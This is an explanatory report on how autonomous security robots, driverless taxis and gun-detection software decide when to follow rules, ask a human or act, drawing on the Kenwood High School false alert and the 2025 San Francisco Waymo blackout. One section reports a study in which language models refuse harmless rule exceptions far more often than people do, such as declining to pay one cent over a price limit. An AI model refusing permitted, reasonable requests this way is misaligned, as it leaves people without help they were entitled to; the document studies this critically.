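This is good evidence that people follow few procedures to the letter, at least at that plant, but weaker evidence that the departures were safe. If one adaptation in 10,000 caused an accident, the chance of seeing no accident in 468 adaptations would still be 0.9999⁴⁶⁸, or about 95%. That accident rate would be a serious problem at a plant where workers make thousands of adaptations a month.

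One could instead write better rules. Ashraf (2025), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, argues that existing procedures often fail to account for real conditions, and that we need to understand typical adaptations better to write more flexible ones. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" for a solution that makes a problem worse, and they extend the term from automation to other remedies, including procedures. Adding a rule after every incident can easily have this effect, because twenty rules form 190 pairs that might conflict, and forty rules form 780. In the garage, the rewritten rule 3 already needed a clause that puts staying with a person ahead of recharging.

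Before breaking a rule that seems pointless, a system also needs to know why the rule was written. If the garage robot is barred from the landing outside the stairwell and a man is lying there, the rule looks absurd. Ignoring it may be right if the owners wrote it to keep the robot out of people's way, but if they wrote it because the landing cannot bear the robot's weight, the robot may fall through the floor onto someone. Storing the reason with each rule would help both the software and the next security manager.

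### How language models and people treat exceptions

An owner who relies on a language model for judgement should know whether it breaks rules when people would. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested this with ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to break it that varied across six levels of strength. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. The researchers tested 303 people in the United States in December 2024. Each person saw every scenario at one randomly chosen level, answered yes or no, and explained the answer. The researchers gave the same questions to thirteen language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

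People were flexible when the violation was small or the reason was good. If flour was one cent too expensive, 92.3% would still buy it. If someone up ahead had fainted and no other car was on the road, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse to deliver one 15 miles outside it.

The models mostly refused whatever the level. Across 60 comparisons, covering ten scenarios at six levels each, OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. OpenAI's o1 wouldn't take back a shirt that had arrived torn, because the customer could not return it in its original condition. In that case, 72.7% of people would process the return.

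Prompting the models to reason more carefully about ethics made little difference. GPT-4o refused to pay the extra cent whether the prompt asked it to reason from consequences, duties or virtues, and each time it gave a justification that fit the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini and people from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on people's answers did more. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

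| Extra training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, since 50 answers with explanations per scenario helped the model more than 303 without, but the Gemini results do not, because that model did slightly better without explanations. The two sets of results also cover different scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected most of the training files.

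The last row is the most relevant to unlisted events because the models had to handle policies they had not trained on. A further check on how their answers varied with the level of violation suggested that they had not reduced the gap just by saying yes more often. Oddly, Gemini came closer to people on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on with explanations. One possible reason is that the result for unfamiliar scenarios combines several trained models, whose errors may partly cancel out.

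The experiment also required people and models to answer yes or no, so they could not choose to ask, an option that matters in security work. In one refusal, GPT-4o added that the shopper should tell the friend about the price, and a quick phone call may well be the best answer there. A patrol system that refuses to break a rule and phones an operator is much less dangerous than one that refuses and drives on, but the experiment would count both as refusals.

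The majority view is not always right either. The participants were not specialists and nobody held them to their answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might keep closer to the policy, and that rigid compliance may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many others. An owner who wants a model to handle exceptions could follow the researchers' recommendation and train it on decisions by the site's own operators, with their reasons. The model would also learn the operators' bad habits, such as dismissing every alert about the cleaner.

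The newest models in the paper's April 2026 version are Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, so it cannot show whether current models are equally rigid. An owner would also have to test for the opposite failure, in which a model makes exceptions that people would refuse.

### What each choice costs

A rough calculation can show when to continue, ask or act. In this invented example, the garage robot finds a person lying on the ground, and p is the chance that it is an emergency. Points measure how bad each outcome would be, on an arbitrary scale.

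- Continuing the patrol costs 1000p. It costs nothing if the person is fine and 1,000 points if not.
- Asking the operator costs 5 + 50p. The operator's time costs 5 points on every call, and the delay costs another 50 in an emergency.
- Acting alone, which here means calling an ambulance without asking anyone, costs 60 − 50p. That is 60 points if the person is fine, because the crew comes for nothing and someone else may need it. In an emergency it is 10 points, since the robot may give the crew poor directions.

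Asking has a lower expected loss than continuing once p exceeds 5/950, or about 0.5%, where 1000p = 5 + 50p. Acting alone has a lower expected loss than asking once p exceeds 55/100, or 55%, where 5 + 50p = 60 − 50p. Asking is the best choice between these two values.

The range is so wide that the robot doesn't need a precise estimate of p. If its model put the chance at 5% when it was 30%, the robot would still make the right choice. This tolerance is useful because models' confidence estimates are often unreliable.

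Now suppose the operator answers slowly, and the delay adds a penalty of 500 points in an emergency. The expected penalty for asking is then 5 + 500p points.

| Chance of an emergency | Continue | Ask, quick answer | Ask, slow answer | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| 20% | 200 | 15 | 105 | 50 |
| 80% | 800 | 45 | 405 | 20 |

Asking is now better than continuing only above 5/500, or 1%, and acting alone is best from 55/550, or 10%, upwards. Slow answers therefore raise the lower limit of the range in which asking is best and reduce its upper limit. An owner who does not want the robot to act alone has a strong reason to pay for quick answers.

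The lower limit also matters. In the earlier base-rate example, 0.94% of the alerts were true. At that value of p, the expected loss from continuing is 9.4 points, while the expected loss from asking is 5.5 points with a quick answer and 9.7 with a slow one. When answers are slow, ignoring this detector's alerts is therefore slightly better than asking about them, although nobody would want to write that into a procedure.

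Stopping without telling anyone is not on the list because it is never better than driving on. The person gets no more help, and the robot may also block the ramp. If blocking the ramp adds 2 points, the total is 1000p + 2. Stopping can be worthwhile, though, when the robot uses the time to learn something. Suppose p is 2% when the robot first sees the person, and the robot then watches for 30 seconds. A person in an emergency stays still for that long in 90% of cases, and anyone else in 10%.

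- If the person stays still, p rises to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%, and the robot should ask.
- If the person moves, p falls to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.882), or about 0.2%, and the robot can continue.

Asking at once would carry a penalty of 5 + 50 × 0.02 = 6 points. Watching first carries an average penalty of 3.5 points, plus any harm caused by the 30-second delay. Most of the reduction comes from calls the operator no longer has to take. But 2 of the 3.5 points come from emergencies in which the person moves and the robot drives off, and an owner may find that harder to accept than the average suggests.

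The results are only as reliable as the penalties assigned to each outcome. If the penalty for a missed emergency is 10,000 points instead of 1,000, asking is worthwhile once p reaches 0.05%. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to change p. Once people know that the robot will stay beside anyone on the ground, a burglar can have an accomplice lie down to keep it away from the break-in.

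### Pre-authorised actions, prohibitions and reports

Between strict rules and open-ended judgement there is a middle way, in which the owners let the system choose only from a short list of actions they have approved in advance. They add a few prohibitions that hold whatever the system's assessment of the situation, and require a report of every departure from the procedure. For the garage robot, this could mean three more rules:

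7. If no other rule fits, or the rule that fits would leave a person without help, do one or more of the following: stop, back away up to 20 metres along the route just driven, switch on the lights, speak to the person, or open a call to the operator.
8. Never touch or push a person, cross police tape, unlock a door, or switch off recording or reporting.
9. Report every departure within a minute, with a picture, the rule that would normally apply, what the robot did instead and how it ended.

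All the actions in rule 7 are easy to undo. If the robot backs away unnecessarily, it can drive forward again, and if it speaks to a man who is repairing his car, he will be mildly annoyed. Sounding a siren and sending a picture don't qualify, because a siren can start a rush for the exits and a picture sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. An ambulance call can only be partly undone, since the operator can cancel it but the crew can't recover the time it has lost. Because waiting can do more harm when answers are slow, the owners might still approve the call under narrow conditions, for example when the person has been motionless for 30 seconds and does not reply to the robot, and the operator has not answered within a minute.

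A short list of actions also restores much of the predictability of strict rules. Testers cannot foresee which action the model will choose in every scene, but they can try all five and check that none does much harm when chosen in the wrong scene. They have to take location into account, because backing away 20 metres is harmless on an empty level but less so on a ramp with a car coming up behind.

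In Chandler, a retreat along the robot's own route would have suited such a list. It also helps with unverified orders. A prankster who tells a delivery robot to go back 20 metres only delays someone's food, so the company can let the robot comply without knowing who is speaking. But an order to leave the area, open the compartment or follow someone needs proof of who gave it.

Some companies already have a phone line that emergency responders can use. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* lets an officer phone to have its driverless taxis redirected or kept out of an area. The officer gives a name, agency, badge number, the coordinates of the closure and the reason for it. Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) has pages on an emergency hotline, an emergency stop and powering off its delivery vehicle. Plans like these should make it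 harder for impostors to divert a vehicle, though someone could still give a false badge number. Phoning is also slow, and an officer watching for a gunman is unlikely to stop and read out coordinates, which is a good reason for vehicles to be able to retreat harmlessly as well.

Prohibitions need testing against awkward cases, because even a rule without exceptions can defeat its purpose. If the police put up their tape after a robot has already gone inside, "never cross police tape" keeps it in the place they want it to leave. The owners should check that every situation they can think of leaves at least one permitted action, and name a person who can lift a prohibition for a single occasion. Most people in the exceptions experiment would have run the red light for someone who had fainted, but for a machine that might mistake a bag of rubbish for a person, it seems better to keep the prohibition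 absolute and let a human make the exception.

The reports let the owners improve the procedure. If the robot departs from rule 2 on twelve nights out of fourteen because of the same delivery van, the owners can write a rule about the van. This applies, on a small scale, Dekker's advice to study the gap between procedure and practice. But a robot that carried out 300 steps a night and adapted them as often as the petrochemical workers did would send about 99 reports a night, so the software should group repeated departures and list new kinds first.

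A robot can report only the departures from the procedure that its software recognises. When it plays the closing announcement to an unconscious man, its log shows that it followed rule 3, and it sends no report. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the video against the procedure from time to time, as the researchers did at the petrochemical plant, and the sample has to include nights when the robot reported nothing.

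## Deciding when to ask a person and delivering the request

Rule 7 lets the garage robot call the operator, but it doesn't specify when the robot should call or what it should send. If the robot calls about everything, the operator will soon ignore it. Even a well-timed call can do harm if the operator's answer reaches only some of the people who saw the alert.

### Five triggers

The simplest trigger for calling a person is an event on a predefined list, such as smoke. A high anomaly score can catch some events the list leaves out, but it also triggers unnecessary calls about things like traffic cones and wet floors.

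A model that has to choose between several actions can ask a person when its confidence is low, but this works only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested this on language models carrying out tasks in runs of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only how far the run had progressed. Some overconfidence also appeared only late in the runs, and averaging over all stages hid it. An owner who checks a model's confidence on short runs may therefore get too favourable a result.

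A robot can call for help when it stops making progress, even if it doesn't understand the scene. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used two such rules as a baseline for an exploring robot. The robot called for help if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if the area it had explored had not grown for 10 seconds. Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, these rules apply whether the cause is mud, a locked gate or a prankster. However, they don't detect emergencies that leave the robot's progress unaffected.

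The remaining trigger is a bystander's request. A person who presses the alert button has already noticed and recognised the event, so the robot should pass the request on without first comparing it with an anomaly score. Pranks will waste some of the operator's time, and somebody has to check that the button is connected, which nobody had done in Huntington Park. For the toddler in the locked car, a passer-by may be the only trigger that works, because the scene isn't on any list, looks ordinary, may not lower the model's confidence and doesn't slow the robot down.

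### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

An owner who uses low confidence as a trigger has to choose a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots directed by a language model and called the result KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The language models used in the paper are now old, but recent studies still build on the method or compare their own methods with it.

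It has six steps.

1. *Options.* The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. *Confidence.* The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software reads off the probability it gives each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against actions that take more words to describe.
3. *Calibration scores.* People mark the right answer in a set of past cases. The score of each case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
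4. *Quantile.* The owner chooses a tolerable error rate, ε. With N past cases, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called q.
5. *Prediction set.* In a new case, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the *prediction set*.
6. *Act or ask.* If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

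Suppose the garage robot has three possible actions plus "none of these", and its owners have marked 19 past cases. The sorted scores are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.75 and 0.92. The owners accept an error rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th score, 0.75. An option stays in the set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

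| Scene | Drive on | Play the announcement | Stop and wait | None of these | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman walks to her car | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Drives on |
| A man sits on the floor after closing time | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Asks whether to play the announcement or wait |
| Water runs out of a ceiling lamp | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.78 | Asks what to do |

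In the last scene, the only remaining option is "none of these", which a robot cannot carry out, so it has to ask a person there too.

Changing the error rate changes how often the robot asks. At 20%, q is the 16th score, 0.57, and the threshold rises to 0.43. The robot would then play the announcement to the man on the floor without asking anyone. At 5%, q is the 19th score, 0.92, and the threshold falls to 0.08. All four options then remain, so the robot asks the operator to choose among all of them.

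*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works. If the new case is of the same sort as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. In Ren and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, the model was biased towards the last two letters, whatever they stood for, but the system still reached its target, though it had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

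Ren and colleagues used a better model for a robot that disposed of rubbish and put things away in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot reached a correct plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they pass a fixed total, needed help in 81% of cases to reach a correct plan as often. In another test, a robot arm sorting toy food asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, but an operator supervising several robots could not handle such frequent requests.

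### When the new case is unlike the old ones

The 90% target is an average over all cases, so the robot could meet it while choosing wrongly in every emergency. If one case in a thousand is an emergency, those mistakes would account for only 0.1 of the 10 percentage points of permitted error. Hullman and colleagues note that some writers present the figure as if it applied to the individual case.

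Even if the set contains the right answer in 90% of all cases, the robot may be right less often when it acts alone. For example, the right answer may be missing from the set in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the robot acts alone in 600 cases, including all 100 of those, it is wrong in about 17% of the cases that no person checks.

The owners could calibrate emergencies separately, but this takes a lot of data. With an error rate of 10%, the method needs at least nine past emergencies to set a threshold. With only eight, the threshold would be the score at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth score. At one emergency every ten nights, collecting nine takes about 90 nights. An error rate of 1% requires 99 emergencies, or about 990 nights.

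Unlisted events cause a more basic problem. The argument about the 20 places assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. An event unlike anything in the calibration set breaks this assumption. For the toddler in the locked car, the model might give "drive on" a probability of 0.93. The set would then contain only that action, and the robot would drive on without asking anyone, as it did past the woman walking to her car.

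Adding "none of these" to the options helps only if the model gives it enough probability when it is the right answer. The owners can make this more likely by staging odd scenes in the garage and including them in the calibration set. That covers events similar to the staged ones but doesn't restore the guarantee for others. Setting a lower error rate doesn't restore it either, though the robot will catch some of those other events because it will ask more often about everything.

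Ren and colleagues also say they assume that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption is doubtful for any patrol robot whose object detector reports billboards that aren't there, as the detector in Elhafsi and colleagues' simulation did.

### Asking too often and not often enough

Recent studies have tested ways to make robots ask for help less often without making them overconfident. These studies mostly concern robot arms and exploring robots, so their figures don't carry over directly to security patrols, but they show which methods have worked so far.

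A system can ask for different kinds of help depending on the problem. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a robot arm whose control program proposes ten possible movements. Other software predicts the result of each and describes it in words, and a vision-language model judges which result fits the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options. If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls. A security robot could make the same distinction, since an operator can answer "Is this man a tenant?" in five seconds but needs several minutes to steer the robot out of a place where it is stuck.

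Yuan and colleagues also found that a model easily becomes overconfident. Asked to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, the arm might propose ten movements that all end at the right-hand hole. The model then tended to pick that hole and ignore the possibility that the user was left-handed. Prompting it to reason step by step before stating its confidence made it underconfident instead, and it asked clarifying questions in nearly 100% of cases. The system met the 85% target with fewer unnecessary questions when the model first listed what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judged the options for each meaning separately.

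With Yuan and colleagues' method, people intervened in 6% of the steps when the arm moved a cup, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several control programs triggered the request. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The researchers counted a clarifying question as a single step of intervention, which favours their method somewhat, but they did not count the effort of watching constantly in the first comparison. The calibration used 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, and the test used 40 from the same mix, so the test couldn't show how the method handles a new kind of instruction.

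In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to recognise when a robot arm needs help. The arm's model produces movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and the network looks for patterns in the model's uncertainty from token to token. One version of the network learned from runs in which an expert had marked every step where the arm needed help, and another learned from runs labelled only as successes or failures. They compared the network with a baseline that applied a conformal threshold to a single uncertainty score per step.

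| Method | Steps needing help that it flagged | Requests that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on marked steps | 78% | 80% |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes of runs | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% |

The conformal threshold met its target of missing no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. But the guarantee does not limit unnecessary requests, and two in three requests were unnecessary.

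Training INSIGHT on run outcomes, which is cheaper than having an expert mark every step, made it ask for help too rarely. In real-time tests, the version trained on outcomes made 0.12 requests per successful run and 1.6 per failed run, and first asked at about step 8 in failed runs. The version trained on marked steps made 0.71 and 7.1 requests, and first asked between steps 5 and 6. Most owners of a patrol robot would probably prefer the version that asks earlier, if they could afford the expert's work.

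When Karli and colleagues moved the objects or added unfamiliar ones, all the methods got worse. The conformal threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it made so many false requests that its accuracy was close to chance. They point out that its guarantee no longer holds under these changes. The figures imply that the arm needed help in about 27% of steps. Help is needed far less often on patrol, so a much larger share of requests there would be unnecessary.

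Jiang and colleagues trained a program on 134 simulated missions to request help when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help is likely to make a difference. Lin and colleagues recommend nearly the same criterion for language-model agents, arguing that the chance of failure matters less than whether stepping in would change the outcome.

Twenty people then supervised a Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while also checking pictures of objects it had found. One session had no alerts, one had alerts from the two progress rules, and one had alerts from the trained program.

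| | No alerts | Progress rules | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score reported by participants | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8 useful and 9 useless alerts per session for the progress rules, and 7 useful and 4 useless ones for the trained program. So most of the alerts the trained program left out were useless. However, participants did not trust the robot significantly more or find the alerts significantly more useful.

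Security owners should be careful about copying this training goal. The program was rewarded for the area it explored, so a man lying beside his car would affect its reward only if he blocked the way. It also learned to ask less often when help was unlikely to be useful. A program trained this way might stop calling for help if its operator often responded badly. In an emergency, it should call a second operator instead.

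### Kenwood High School, 2025

Armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though the software had requested a human decision and received the correct one within two minutes.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside the school with friends after football practice. He had eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket, as Griffin (2025) reports. The school's cameras ran Omnilert, the same gun-detection software as at Antioch High School. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times:

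- 19:04: Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- 19:05–19:06: The school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a Safe Schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 19:17: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, this officer calls the local precinct.
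- 19:23: The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal's call came at least 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the police arrived 6 minutes after that. Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, the video shows officers handcuffing and searching him, then letting him go and showing him the picture from the alert. Several officers concluded that the object in the picture looked more like a bag than a weapon.

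Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to The Baltimore Banner. On a phone screen, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and spoke with the police, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

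Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The school system says that only its safety professionals decide on an alert, and that other administrators and staff receive notifications "for awareness purposes". It isn't clear that the principal could have known this. School officials told investigators that principals were trained in person before the system went live, but nobody supplied attendance records, so the inspector general could not verify it. The report found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The school system's own accounts also differ. A spokesperson first told Griffin that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but the statement a week later promised reminders about following protocols and told administrators with concerns to contact one of two executive directors.

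The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The rest were not necessarily errors, since some may have shown toy guns or officers' own weapons. But because nearly every alert ends without a police response, the cancellation message matters at least as much as the original alert, and at Kenwood it was easier to miss.

People still disagree about what set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the picture still looks like a gun to most people. The inspector general wrote that the software had not mistaken a bag for a threat but had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Allen said the picture looked like a bag of crisps. The company's and the inspector general's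 explanations may overlap, because the shape of a hand and what it holds are hard to separate in a small image. More training pictures of shiny packaging might help prevent another false alert if the bag caused this one, but if the hand did, a phone or a wallet could have the same effect.

The company's monitoring team had looked at the image and forwarded it as verified before the school system's staff saw it. The two groups checked the alert within two minutes and came to opposite conclusions. Having a person review every alert therefore gives the owner little assurance unless the owner knows how often the reviewers are right.

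Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and not race or gender. That describes what the designers intended. A comparison of false-alarm rates between groups of students would be stronger evidence, but the press reports do not mention one. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that examining the software could not answer.

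### What a request must contain

The Kenwood alert had good evidence and quick reviewers, and it failed on who decides and who hears about the decision. A request from the garage robot should therefore settle both in advance. An invented example for the man beside his car has seven parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Man lying on the ground, no movement for 30 seconds, no reply when spoken to; whole picture, close-up and ten-second clip |
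| Location | Level 2, bay 31, nearest entrance on the north side |
| What the robot is doing | Waiting three metres away with its lights on |
| Who decides | Dana Reyes, night operator |
| Deadline | 00:43, one minute after the alert |
| Without an answer | The robot calls an ambulance, and the alert goes to the deputy |
| Status | Open; this line changes for everyone when Reyes decides |

The evidence should separate what the sensors recorded from what the software inferred. If the sensors recorded "no movement for 30 seconds" but the operator reads "unconscious man", the operator may repeat that guess to the ambulance service as a fact. Something similar may have happened at Kenwood, where reviewers cancelled a software alert, but it became a report of a suspicious person with a weapon after passing through a principal, a resource officer and a precinct. Each message should carry its origin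 and status, for example "camera software alert, cancelled by school safety staff at 19:06".

If the robot asks the operator to choose between actions, the list should always include "something else". A prediction set is short because the software has already discarded options, and in an event its procedures do not cover, it may have discarded the right one. Hullman and colleagues also point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its options are more credible, so the operator needs the picture as well as the list.

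When fifteen people receive the same alert, each may assume that another is dealing with it, or one may act on it after others have settled it, as happened at Kenwood. Naming one decision-maker avoids both mistakes. Other recipients can still contribute. A principal who recognises the student in the picture, for example, can tell the person named in the alert. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, which then asks principals who the students are. Its safety director told Griffin that the district had had no false positives, but this is weak evidence for the arrangement because the district is much smaller than Baltimore County.

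Still, a short list of recipients makes it less likely that someone will miss a cancellation. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of missing one, independently of the others. With three recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With fifteen, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. But a principal who hears about a real gun two minutes late also locks the doors two minutes late. A compromise would be to send the alert to the reviewers first and release it to the principal automatically if they haven't decided within, say, 30 seconds.

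The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm grows. One minute is reasonable for a motionless man but far too long for someone with a gun, while a car in a fire lane can wait half an hour. The system's default action when nobody answers should depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do. If a school system's gun alerts were wrong as often as Baltimore County's, and it called the police whenever an alert went unanswered, more than 99 of every 100 such calls would send armed officers where they were not needed. Sending the alert to a second reviewer is the better default there, with enough people on duty that alerts rarely go unanswered.

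Corrections are the hardest messages to deliver because people forward alerts by phone and word of mouth. The inspector general recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. This should help if the app shows the current status across the picture, where it stays visible when someone zooms in. People can miss a separate message while they are looking at something else.

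Alert apps do not reach officers in a patrol car, though. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the report warns that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Anyone who passes an alert on should therefore tell the named decision-maker whom they have told, and the decision-maker has to call each of those people if the decision changes. A police dispatcher who hears that a report comes from camera software can also phone the decision-maker while the officers are on their way. At Kenwood there were six minutes to make that call, and the alert had already been closed before they began.

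## Staffing and supporting the people who answer

A request that names one decision-maker and sets a deadline is useful only if that person is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused a fleet of driverless taxis to send its remote staff far more questions than usual, and the answers came too slowly.

### San Francisco, 2025

Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If the software is uncertain, the car can request confirmation from a remote agent that it may cross, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents respond only to such requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they worked in smaller outages.

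The blackout began with a fire at a substation and cut power to nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives roughly this sequence:

- 12:00: The first traffic lights go dark. The cars cross without notable trouble for several hours.
- 15:00: Waymo starts sending some cars back to the depot because its own facilities have lost power.
- 17:00: Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume. Answers slow down, and some cars stand waiting at dark intersections.
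- 17:55: Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 23:00, the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which is consistent at just under 4% of the stops. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, because there were only 829 cars.

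The number of stops does not measure the backlog either. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them, and it has not published how many happened at dark traffic lights or how long the cars waited for an agent. At first it withheld even the total as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative at the commission's January conference spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

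City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. So the company had two overloaded queues, one for the cars and one for the people trying to get the cars moved. The mayor reached an executive almost immediately, but a city can't rely on its mayor to call an executive about every blocked street.

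Waymo apologised for the poor communication. Its staff said the company had not stopped the service sooner because its protocol was to take passengers to their destinations and the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo product director Chinmay Jain says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

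Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The 7,000 crossings partly support him, because they show that the cars could usually handle a dark traffic light. But the software also controlled when the cars asked for help and where they waited, and some waited in the middle of an intersection. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and that Missy Cummings wants backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

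Waymo's remedy is narrow. A message about a power cut would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks and several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

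### A queue with five operators

A well-staffed desk can fall behind quickly. In an invented example, a company runs 100 robots, each sending an average of one help request an hour. A request takes an operator 2 minutes, so one operator can handle 30 an hour and five can handle 150.

The load is 100/30 = 3.3, which means that 3.3 of the five operators are busy on average. Requests come at random times, so all five are sometimes busy at once. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, puts the chance of this at 32.7% here. The mean wait is that chance divided by the spare capacity:

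0.327 / (150 − 100) = 0.0065 hours, or about 24 seconds

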